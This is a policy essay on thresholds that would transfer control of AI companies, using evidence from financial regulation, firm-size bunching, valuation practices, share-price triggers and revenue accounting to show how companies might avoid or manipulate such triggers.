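An authority with discretion can consider facts that no single number includes. The US Congress gave regulators this kind of discretion after the 2008 financial crisis, during which the government rescued AIG, an insurance group whose failure threatened the banks it dealt with. AIG was not a bank, so a rule based on banks' assets would not have covered it.

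The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main US financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a non-bank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress, size, activities or links with other firms could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, have to agree.

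Under its 2012 guidance, the council worked in stages. It first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied those companies using information already available, and asked for more from those that still concerned it. Before the council made a final decision, a company could contest a proposed designation at a hearing.

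This let the council distinguish between companies of similar size. An insurer whose customers can't easily withdraw their money is less vulnerable to a panic than a lender that must renew its borrowing every week. The council could also reverse a designation when a company changed. It designated GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, in 2013 and released it in 2016, after GE Capital sold much of its business.

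The case of MetLife, one of the largest US life insurers, shows what this flexibility can cost:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | Congress creates the council |
| July 2013 | The council makes its first designations and moves MetLife to the last stage of review |
| December 2014 | It designates MetLife |
| January 2015 | MetLife sues |
| March 2016 | A federal judge overturns the designation |
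| January 2018 | The government's appeal ends |
| October 2018 | The council releases Prudential, the last company it had designated |

The last stage of MetLife's review took about 17 months, long enough for the training compute of frontier AI systems to grow about sevenfold at the six-month doubling rate. By contrast, a bank that crossed the law's asset threshold came under stricter supervision without any finding that it was dangerous.

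MetLife won largely because the council had departed from its own guidance. The council had indicated in that guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed that the distress had happened and asked what damage would follow. Judge Rosemary Collyer held that the council had changed its approach without admitting or explaining the change. She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

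An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose it promised in its guidance to assess how likely a model was to help someone build a weapon, but in its decision assumed that someone had used the model to build one and estimated only the deaths. The developer could argue that the regulator had skipped half the test. Clear criteria make decisions more predictable, but they also give companies more grounds to challenge them.

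The council's discretion made the rule uncertain even without a court order. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no companies designated, although Congress had not repealed its power to designate them. In 2019 it adopted guidance requiring it to weigh costs and benefits and assess the likelihood of distress before designating a company, and in 2023 it dropped those requirements. A company could not tell from the statute alone how close it was to being covered.

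The MetLife dispute was about supervision, which the council could later lift. Founders who stood to lose their board permanently would have even more reason to sue, and a judge might hesitate to allow the transfer before the case ended. The EU avoids some of this delay by combining its power to designate individual AI models with a compute threshold, so officials need to review only the models that the threshold misses.

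### Judgement inside the company

A company can also give discretion to one of its own committees, which can act without the hearings that a regulator has to hold. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that gives the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee can therefore stop a model that passes every test but that experienced people still think is dangerous.

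The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the non-profit's board. But many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for these directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Anthropic's arrangements are less explicit. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, did not recall seeing any clear mandate in the company's prospectus for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

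A board can lose a dispute with its chief executive even when it has the legal right to decide. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board needed no threshold or outside finding to do this. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision, so the episode did not directly test a safety judgement.

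## Whether companies hold themselves below the line

A company can delay a trigger tied to its growth by growing more slowly, which wouldn't delay a trigger tied to a date. If crossing the threshold would be burdensome enough, its managers may choose to stop just short of it. AI laws are too new to provide much evidence of this, since California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. But employers, small listed companies and banks have faced legal thresholds for years, and economists have studied how they responded.

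### How economists detect bunching

The number of firms usually falls smoothly as size increases. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) estimated that the number of French manufacturing firms with n employees is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ n¹·⁸. For every 100 firms with 49 employees, there should therefore be about 96 with 50. Economists call an excess of firms just under a line and a gap just above it "bunching". A count of 150 firms with 49 employees and only 50 with 50 would be an example.

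To measure bunching, researchers estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, then compare this with the actual count. A larger excess of firms just below the line, or a wider gap just above it, implies that firms will give up more growth to avoid the rule, and so that the rule costs them more. Researchers can also look for the same pattern in years before the rule existed, or at round numbers with no legal significance. If they find it there too, the rule probably didn't cause it.

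### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many duties at 50 employees. From 1995 to 2007, the period Garicano and colleagues studied, a firm of that size had to set up a works council (a body that represents employees) and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow stricter rules for collective dismissals.

The researchers used tax returns, which cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year. They found unusually many firms with about 46 to 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and unusually few firms from there to about 59. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

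From this pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of the rules to a firm with n employees, for n of 50 or more:

cost = (0.023 × n − 0.941) × the average wage

At an average wage of about €32,000, the cost jumps from nothing at 49 employees to about €6,700 at 50. It reaches roughly €14,000 at 59, which is about the profit a firm would gain by growing from 49 to 59. So a firm that would otherwise have 53 employees does better to stop at 49, while one that would have 80 does better to grow and pay the cost.

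### Did the firms really stay small?

Employers declare their own headcount on tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% just below the line to about 70% at the line. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, so that both declared 49.

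Under-reporting worked because hardly anyone checked. An incorrect headcount on the tax form carried no tax penalty, and employees and unions often had no other figure. When a firm's declared headcount passed 49, its chance of having a works council the following year rose from about 25% to 60%, but the chance barely changed when its actual headcount passed 49. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as those that did not.

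Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much of their result. They pointed out that France employed 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and that firms near the line had longer working hours and higher investment per worker. But under-reporting could also produce some of this evidence. If a firm with 51 employees declares 49, any per-worker figure based on the declared headcount will be about 4% too high.

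Askenazy and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the spike because it comes from payroll records, where errors carry heavy fines for employers. Much of the best-known case of bunching therefore seems to come from firms that grew normally and reported a false headcount. An AI company's payroll records would also show its true headcount, but only if the certifier used them.

### Share values near $75 million

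Misreporting is harder when the variable is a market price. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and pay an auditor to check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a "public float" below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors or controlling shareholders.

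*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) tested whether some companies stayed small to keep the exemption. It compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, before and after the rule. The larger companies made a good comparison because they had little reason to shrink. For most of the period, a company that had crossed the line could become exempt only if its revenue and its float both stayed below $25 million for two years.

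In an April 2008 draft based on 6,946 yearly observations of companies, Gao and colleagues found that the rule made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. Those closest to the line, with a float of at least $45 million, changed their behaviour the most. Compared with smaller exempt companies, they cut investment by 3.3% of total assets, or about $2 million for a company with $60 million in assets. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4% and were more likely to increase cash payments to shareholders.

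The official test used a company's float on one day a year, the last business day of its second quarter. In that quarter, the share of exempt companies' good and bad announcements that were bad news rose by about 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group. These companies were also less likely to report an increase in earnings, and their earnings then rebounded unusually strongly in the third quarter. The result on announcements comes from only 175 company-quarters, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the timing is hard to explain without the test date.

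These companies gave up real investment, so their behavior is better evidence of gaming than the French spike. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers wanted to save their shareholders the cost of the audit or to avoid closer checks on themselves. The motive matters for a contingent control transfer, because the people who would lose the most from it also decide whether the company crosses the line.

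### Banks that slowed down and then jumped

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on US banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found an excess of banks just below both lines. It found no excess at $20 billion or $40 billion, which had no legal significance, or at $10 billion or $50 billion before the act. The excess shrank after Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018.

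Banks bunched just below the thresholds even though the rules cost them little. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the rules at $10 billion cost the same as a 0.41% tax on profits, and that those at $50 billion added another 0.11%. They assumed that a bank's yearly profit is about 1.6% of its assets, so the rules would cost a $10 billion bank about $660,000 a year and a $50 billion bank about $4.2 million. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, perhaps because the banks were lobbying for relief.

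Most banks only delayed crossing the $10 billion line. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks approaching $10 billion slowed their growth, mainly by taking in new deposits more slowly. They then sped up as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks, which let them spread the new costs over a much larger business. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

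The delay lowered banks' return on assets, and when they finally bought other banks, they chose larger and riskier ones. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, also found slower growth in assets and loans among banks just below the lines. In early 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted six regional banks just below $100 billion and five within $50 billion of the $250 billion line. Some of these may have been on their way to crossing a line, but it was becoming easier to get approval for deals that would take banks well past one.

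For a rule on AI companies, a sudden jump past the threshold may matter more than a delay in reaching it. A laboratory that stays just below a capital threshold and then buys a rival would have far more power when the rule activates than if it had grown past the threshold steadily.

### Loans that a borrower can repay for a few days

Companies can also avoid a threshold without giving up any growth if the rule measures them on only one day. The springing covenant, a common clause in business loans, is an example.

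A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement, such as a promise to keep debt below a set multiple of earnings. Many companies have both a long-term loan and a revolving credit facility, which lets them borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains that lenders of revolving credit came to accept a covenant that applies only if the company is using more than a certain share of the facility on the test date. The law firm Proskauer gives 40% as a common level. A contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Financial Covenant Clause in Contracts* sets the level at 35% and, above it, limits a measure of debt minus cash to 7.4 times earnings.

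Suppose a company with that contract earns $100 million a year and has borrowed half of its $100 million credit facility. Its net debt is 7.8 times its earnings, over the limit. Shortly before the quarter ends, it uses $20 million of its cash to repay part of the facility, then borrows the money again a few days later.

| | 20 March | 31 March (test date) | 5 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term loan | $770 million | $770 million | $770 million |
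| Borrowed from the facility | $50 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Cash | $40 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Debt minus cash | $780 million | $780 million | $780 million |
| Multiple of earnings | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Does the debt limit apply? | Not a test date | No, only 30% in use | Not a test date |

The covenant doesn't apply because the company is using less than 35% of the facility on 31 March, even though its net debt never changes. Practical Law (2019) confirms that a borrower can avoid the covenant this way, depending on how much it owes when the lender would measure compliance. The example shows that avoidance is cheap, but there is little public evidence of how often borrowers reach the test or repay to avoid it.

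Averaging would largely solve the problem. If the company owed $50 million for 85 days of a 90-day quarter and $30 million for the other five, its average would be about $49 million, well over the line. A cumulative variable would also work, because total capital raised and the training compute that went into a finished model can't fall for a week and then recover. A rule that counted the chips a company was renting on 31 December would have the same weakness as the covenant.

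### What staying small would cost an AI company

A slow-growing firm can stay below a line for years without giving up much growth. If a French firm with 49 employees would otherwise grow by 5% a year, staying at 49 leaves it two or three employees smaller than it would have been after the first year, and about five smaller after the second.

An AI company whose sales are running at $300 million a year and doubling every six months would bring in about $650 million over the next 12 months and $2.6 billion over the 12 months after that. To stay under California's $500 million threshold, it would have to give up about $150 million of sales in the first year and $2.1 billion in the second. It would also have much less time to plan, because it would grow from 90% of a threshold to 100% in about four weeks, while a firm growing by 5% a year would take more than two years.

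Staying below a training-compute threshold also puts a developer at a growing disadvantage if its rivals keep scaling. If a developer kept its models just under 10²⁶ FLOP while a rival started at the same level and doubled its training compute every six months, the rival's largest model would use 16 times as much compute after two years. The developer could make up some of the difference with better methods, but its rival could use those too.

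Nearly all the banks that approached the line eventually crossed it. A fast-growing AI company will probably do the same if crossing brings more reporting or an outside audit, because the growth is worth far more than the cost of complying.

A trigger that transfers control gives founders a reason to keep the company below the line, because they personally lose control but bear only part of the loss from slower growth. Founders with the smallest stakes have the strongest reason to resist the transfer, as with the extra votes that Bebchuk and Kastiel studied.

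A founder with a 2% stake who values control at $1 billion would accept a loss to the company of up to $50 billion to stay below the line. Investors and employees would bear most of that loss and would try to prevent it, and a company that fell far behind might not be worth controlling. Even so, drafters should expect much more resistance to a threshold that moves board seats than the bank studies alone suggest.

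### Ways round each line

Founders can keep control without limiting their company's growth if it can grow in a form that the rule doesn't count. The table compares what a company would give up by staying below each line with the most obvious way to get around that line.

| Threshold | Cost of really staying below | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Unfinished work, or more automation | Hire contractors through an agency |
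| Revenue | Lost customers and sales | Sell through a partner or joint venture |
| Capital raised | Fewer chips and researchers | Lease chips instead of raising money to buy them |
| Training compute | A weaker model | Build on another developer's model |

Headcount is the easiest trigger to avoid. If a company needs 1,000 people and the line is 500, it could employ 499 and hire the other 501 through an agency. If the agency charges $60,000 a year more per worker than the company would pay an employee, staying below the line would cost about $30 million a year, a small amount for a company that spends billions on computing.

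A company could avoid crossing a capital threshold almost as easily by leasing chips. If it had raised $5.5 billion and needed $2 billion of chips, selling shares to pay for them would take it over a $6 billion threshold. If a cloud provider bought the chips and leased them to the company, it would have the same computing power and stay below the threshold. Leasing would not help with a training-compute threshold, because the operations count towards the model whoever owns the chips. Nor would it help for long with a threshold based on compute spending, because the rent would count. A company could, however, exploit ambiguities in what counts as training compute.

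A company can keep revenue out of the count by earning it through a joint venture, a business that several companies own together. Suppose a developer earns $400 million itself and owns 40% of a joint venture that earns $300 million. If it doesn't control the venture, its total under California's affiliates rule is $400 million, which is below the line.

### Rules that add the pieces together

Lawmakers have long known that companies may split up to stay below a threshold, so many thresholds have aggregation rules, which add related businesses together. Ballew and colleagues note that Dodd-Frank prevents a bank holding company from avoiding the $10 billion requirements by dividing its banks into smaller ones. California and New York count a developer's affiliates for the same reason. Splitting up has drawbacks even without such a rule. Garicano and colleagues point out that a French firm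 that divides itself in two must file separate accounts, show that each part operates independently and accept some loss of control. They found a break at 50 employees among stand-alone firms as well as among members of larger groups, so splitting up can't explain all the bunching in the tax data.

Most aggregation rules depend on control, so they miss a joint venture that nobody controls. The EU's definition of small and medium-sized companies partly fills this gap. It counts all the staff and revenue of companies under common control, plus a proportional share of the staff and revenue of any company in which the business owns 25% to 50%. Under that method, the developer with the joint venture would have $520 million in revenue ($400 million plus 40% of $300 million) and would be over California's line.

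Even a proportional rule misses companies connected only by contract. US law caps the fees that banks with at least $10 billion in assets can earn when customers pay by debit card. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a policy institute critical of such thresholds, explains that financial-technology companies earn higher fees by working with banks below that size. These companies can grow very large and still earn the higher fees, as long as each partner bank stays small. An AI developer could similarly let several independent companies sell its model, each with its own revenue.

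To cover contracted staff and leased chips, the rule has to count what a company uses as well as what it owns. French labour law does this for staff. According to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), an employer must include in its headcount agency workers and other companies' employees who have worked on its premises for at least a year, in proportion to the time they spent there. An AI rule could count contractors the same way, and add the value of long chip leases to the capital a company has raised.

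But a broader definition is harder to check. In France, an outsider needed the details of every employment contract to calculate the legal headcount. Neither the workers nor a union trying to organise them could get these, so they relied on the tax return. An AI company should therefore give the certifier access to its payroll, agency contracts and leases before the rule takes effect.

A well-defined threshold can also be easy to avoid if the measurement period is badly chosen. For much of the time that Askenazy and colleagues studied, a French firm had to set up a works council only after spending 12 of the previous 36 months above the line, so a brief dip didn't erase the months already counted. A 2019 law instead made some duties depend on staying above the line for five consecutive years, which let a firm restart the count by dropping below it once.

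Drafters can't list every workaround in advance, so US merger rules include a general provision that disregards any arrangement a company uses to avoid reporting a deal and applies the law to the substance of the transaction. An AI rule could do the same for a lease or joint venture meant to keep a company below the line. That purpose could be hard to prove, though, because a fast-growing AI company usually has ordinary business reasons to lease chips.

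## Whether financial figures can be manipulated

Many of the French employers who declared 49 staff kept growing and underreported their headcount. A company could also falsify its accounts, but auditors look for false figures and inventing them is a crime. A more likely problem for a financial trigger is a figure that follows all the accounting rules but still misrepresents the company's size. This can happen with both valuation and revenue.

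### Why a private company's valuation can mislead

A private company's headline valuation comes from its latest sale of shares. The usual formula multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares in every class, including shares that the company has set aside for employees but not yet issued. Investors in the newest round often get special protections. They may be paid first if the company is sold cheaply, or receive extra shares if it goes public at a low price. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, which has none of these protections and is worth less, but the formula values it at the same price as the newest shares.

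In October 2014 the payments company Square sold new shares at $15.46 each. It promised the buyers at least $18.56 worth of stock per share if it went public. Its headline valuation of $6 billion came from multiplying the $15.46 price by all 388 million Square shares of every kind. When Square went public 13 months later at $9 a share, it had to give those buyers an extra $93 million of stock.

Gornall and Strebulaev's *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020) estimated what 135 US "unicorns" were really worth. Unicorns are private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. The method had three steps:

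1. Use each company's legal filings to work out which classes of shares it had issued and what each class was entitled to.
2. Assume that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares, including the protections.
3. Model the prices at which the company might later be sold, listed or wound up, and find the present value of the company that would make the newest shares worth what the investors paid.

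Headline valuations were on average 48% above the estimates, and 14 were more than double the estimates. In the 2017 working paper, where the average gap was 50%, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. They valued Square at $2.2 billion, much closer to the $2.66 billion at which it went public than to its $6 billion headline valuation.

The estimates depend on the second step, because investors may overpay in a boom. They depend less on how much a company's value can fluctuate in the model. For a typical unicorn, the overstatement stayed between 26% and 31% across a broad range of assumptions.

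### How a guarantee raises the headline

Suppose a company has 90 million shares and needs $100 million. Once it has the money, it is equally likely to be worth $1.95 billion or $50 million, an average of $1 billion. It can sell the new investor ordinary shares, or shares with a right to the first $100 million if the company fails.

| | Ordinary shares | Shares with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold | 10 million | 7.5 million |
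| Price per share | $10 | $13.33 |
| Total shares | 100 million | 97.5 million |
| Headline valuation | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Investor's payout if the company succeeds | $195 million | $150 million |
| Investor's payout if it fails | $5 million | $50 million |
| Average value of the investor's stake | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average value of everyone else's stake | $900 million | $900 million |

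The guarantee makes each new share more valuable, so the investor accepts fewer of them for the same money. The headline valuation rises by 30%, although the company's prospects and the average value of each side's stake are unchanged. A control transfer set to activate at a valuation of $1.2 billion would therefore activate with the guarantee but not without it.

A company's headline valuation can rise while its real value falls. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares with a promise to repay investors twice what they put in. Its headline valuation rose 36% from the previous round, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its real value fell 67%. They add that such terms may just reflect a difficult market for raising money.

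Founders who wanted to avoid a trigger would do the reverse and offer new investors fewer protections, which lowers the share price. They could also borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares and can delay setting a price. A small change in valuation may be enough to determine whether a company meets the trigger. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so a headline valuation less than 4% higher would have crossed a $1 trillion threshold (Anthropic, 2026).

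An appraiser could value each class of shares separately, and US private companies already commission appraisals of their common stock for tax purposes. But Gornall and Strebulaev point out that these appraisals tend to use assumptions that produce low values, because low values reduce tax. Founders trying to stay under a threshold would benefit from the same assumptions.

### When a price trigger changes the price

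A listed company has a market price, which is harder for one investor's contract to distort. But a rule that depends on the price can change what the shares are worth. Economists have studied this problem in contingent convertibles, bonds that turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble, reducing its debts without a government rescue. Under some proposals, the bonds would convert when the bank's share price fell below a set level.

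Suppose a bank has 10 million shares and $100 million of bonds that convert into 30 million new shares if the share price is below $5. After paying its other debts, it has $160 million left. If investors expect no conversion, they subtract the $100 million owed on the bonds and value the shares at $6 each ($60 million ÷ 10 million), so the bonds don't convert. If they expect conversion, they value the shares at $4 each ($160 million ÷ 40 million), so the bonds do convert. The bank's finances are the same in both cases, so whether the bonds convert depends on what investors expect.

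Now suppose the bank has $140 million left and the bonds would convert into only 10 million shares. The shares are worth $4 if the bonds don't convert, which is below the trigger, but $7 if they do, which is above it. No share price is therefore consistent with the rule.

Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *Design of Contingent Capital with Stock Price Trigger for Conversion*, traced both problems to shares and bonds being claims on the same assets. They argued that there can be a single price only if conversion moves no value between shareholders and bondholders, and that a price trigger is open to manipulation without a single price. In the first example, a bondholder who would gain $20 million from conversion could try to cause it by selling the bank's shares until other investors expected it too.

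Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in Sundaresan and Wang's 2015 proof. A single price can exist after all when conversion hurts the existing shareholders, as in the first example. Their model follows the share price continuously, whereas the example tests it only once, so the first problem may matter most for rules with a fixed test date. Their correction doesn't cover the second problem, where conversion helps the shareholders. *Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) summarises evidence that both problems also appear in market experiments.

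A control transfer pays nobody directly, but it will affect the share price if investors think the company would be worth more or less under its new directors. Suppose the transfer happens if the price is above $100 on a set date:

| What investors think of the new directors | Price if they expect no transfer | Price if they expect a transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would make the company less valuable | $104 | $96 | No consistent price |
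| They would make it more valuable | $96 | $104 | Two consistent prices |
| They would make no difference | $104 | $104 | One price, and control moves |

In the first row, investors might sell whenever the price neared $100, because a transfer would cost them money. The price could then stay just under $100 while the company kept growing. In the second row, founders could keep control by persuading investors that the transfer won't happen.

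These problems arise only when the share price is near the $100 threshold. If the shares were worth $150 under the founders and $138 under the new directors, both prices would be above $100, so control would pass to the new directors whichever price was used.

Dilution from the OpenAI Foundation's warrant could affect whether the warrant's tenfold condition is met. If the new shares came to 5% of the company, a share price that had risen 10.2-fold without them would have risen only about 9.7-fold with them. The contract would therefore have to specify which price to use.

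### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Even if a trigger doesn't affect the share price, the price may not stay above or below the threshold for long. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they fell below $83 for the first time, amid a wider fall in technology shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They fell as low as $73.85, then recovered to $109.92 on 2 December (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*).

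AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares first closed above $100 on 30 November. The price reached $119.90 on 3 December, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026). The next day it rose to $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

The table shows how three possible triggers would have read these prices.

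| Time of reading | Price | $83 line | $100 line | $110 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | Above | Above | Above |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | Above | Below | Below |
| 20 November, morning | About $86 | Above | Below | Below |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 | Below | Below | Below |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | Above | Above | Below |
| 2 December, afternoon | $109.92 | Above | Above | Below |
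| 3 December, during trading | $119.90 | Above | Above | Above |

With a $100 threshold and a reversible rule, outsiders would have gained control on the first morning, lost it by the afternoon and regained it 11 days later. With a permanent rule, the founders would have lost control because of a price that lasted less than a day. Anthropic's models and its influence on the world changed far less than its share price over those two weeks. Averaging the price over several months would prevent most of these brief changes in control.

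Small decisions also matter more when the price is close to the threshold. Founders could time a large sale of their own shares, or an announcement of bad news, for just before the test date. The small listed companies that Gao and colleagues studied seem to have timed their bad news this way. US law forbids trading to move a price, but a founder can usually give another reason for selling.

A trigger based on total market value also needs to define how many shares to count. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. But *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at $97 a share, and 第一财经 gives $1.57 trillion at $119.90, both of which imply only about 13 billion shares.

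The lower count may leave out Amazon's and Google's non-voting Class N shares, although Anthropic's registration statement gives those shares the same economic rights as Class A. Subtracting the two companies' combined 28% stake from 18 billion shares leaves 13 billion. On 3 December, Anthropic was worth $1.57 trillion by the lower count and about $2.2 trillion by the higher one, so a $2 trillion trigger would have activated only under the higher count.

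### Annualised revenue and actual revenue

AI companies often announce their "run-rate" or annualised revenue, which projects revenue from a short period over a whole year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $5 billion in the past 12 months. Some companies instead add up the value of their contracts for the coming year. Companies have a lot of discretion over how they calculate the figure, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

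Annual revenue in audited accounts covers sales the company has already made, and an outside accountant checks that the company followed accounting rules. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's registration statement, which can be compared with the company's announced run rates. OpenAI has not published audited accounts, so its figures come from press reports.

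| | Run rate | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | More than $9 billion | $4.6 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than $47 billion | $19.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion in October, with at least $70 billion forecast for the end of the year | About $35 billion forecast for the year |

Growth explains most of the gap. If a company's sales double every six months, its revenue for the past 12 months is about 54% of its current run rate. The run rate is therefore a more up-to-date measure of a fast-growing company's size, but it is easier to manipulate. If a company persuades a customer to pay for $10 million of computing in May instead of June, May's run rate rises by $120 million while the year's revenue stays the same. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could delay the sale instead.

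Outsiders can also get a private company's run rate badly wrong. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion. Based on the earlier reports, which were $20 billion higher, OpenAI would have appeared to pass a $60 billion trigger when it was well short of it.

Run rate and annual revenue are easy to confuse years later. Dario Amodei has given Anthropic's 2023 revenue as $100 million, but the registration statement shows only $41 million, so his figure may have been a run rate from the end of the year. The lower figure is about a twelfth of California's $500 million threshold, while the higher one is a fifth.

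### Gross and net revenue

Two companies can also count the same sale differently. Many customers buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, which keeps part of the price. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense (the gross method), while OpenAI counts only the part it receives (the net method).

In 2025 about 47% of Anthropic's revenue, or $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. 龙's Chinese summary of a Reuters report, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, puts the fees Anthropic paid them at about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of that revenue. If Anthropic subtracted those fees from its revenue, its 2025 total would be about $4.2 billion instead of $4.6 billion, or 8% less.

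OpenAI reportedly told its investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. That amount is plausible, because the fees would have made up about $3.6 billion of the $47 billion run rate in May 2026 if the proportions of 2025 still held. The method could still be proper, since accounting rules let a seller book the full price if it is the "principal" in the sale. Anthropic argues that it is, because it sets the price and delivers the service. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers either method acceptable in principle if a company uses it consistently.

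A rule that applies the same threshold to every company needs them all to use the same accounting method, even if each already uses its own consistently. Suppose customers pay $530 million for a developer's models, and cloud companies handle the same share of sales and charge the same fees as they did for Anthropic in 2025. The developer would report $530 million gross or about $490 million net, so the accounting method would determine whether it had crossed a $500 million threshold.

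The developer could also rewrite its cloud contracts so that the cloud company set the price and became the principal. Customers would still buy the same models, but the developer might have to report the lower figure. A drafter could prevent this by counting everything customers pay for the developer's models, whoever collects the money. The certifier would then need the cloud companies' sales records as well as the developer's accounts. Investors who tried to put OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on the same basis concluded that they didn't have enough information.

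### Whoever runs the business can influence the figure

Acquisitions offer a longer record of disputes over such figures. In an earn-out, the buyer pays part of the price later, and only if the business reaches a target such as a set level of revenue. The buyer usually runs the business in the meantime, so it makes the decisions that determine whether it has to pay.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled on this conflict in *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq North America Operations* (2015). Qinetiq had bought Cyveillance, a cyber-intelligence company, for $40 million and agreed to pay an earn-out of up to $40 million more if Cyveillance's revenue reached a set level. The contract forbade Qinetiq to divert or defer revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting" the earn-out. Revenue fell short, Qinetiq paid nothing more, and the sellers sued.

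The sellers argued that Qinetiq had broken the contract if it knew its decisions would reduce the earn-out. The court held that the contract required intent, so avoiding the payment had to be at least part of Qinetiq's motive, and the trial judge had found that it wasn't. The court also refused to imply a broader duty to protect the earn-out, because the sellers had asked for more control over how Qinetiq ran the business and failed to get it.

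Founders facing a revenue trigger would be in Qinetiq's position, since they would run the business whose revenue determined whether they kept control. If a customer agrees to pay $120 million for a year of service starting on 1 December, the company books about $10 million that year. Delaying the start to 1 January would move that $10 million into the next year. The founders could say that the engineers needed another month, and under a clause like Qinetiq's, someone would have to prove that the founders were also trying to avoid the trigger.

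An AI company that is raising money is less likely to under-report revenue than a buyer in an earn-out, because it wants investors to see high sales. Qinetiq had no need to impress anyone with Cyveillance's revenue. A company that reported revenue of $550 million to investors and $490 million to a regulator would have to explain the difference. The explanation could be honest if the first figure was a gross run rate and the second was net revenue for the last calendar year. The rule therefore has to specify which figure counts. The certifier also needs to see the customer contracts, because the accounts alone won't show why a sale began in January instead of December.

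## Whether capability tests give a true reading

Capability evaluations have no equivalent of the accounting rules that set when a company counts a sale, or of the auditor who checks that it followed them. Whoever runs an evaluation chooses the tasks, the tools the model can use and when to stop trying to get a better result, and those choices can determine whether the model crosses a threshold.

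### A score shows the least a model can do

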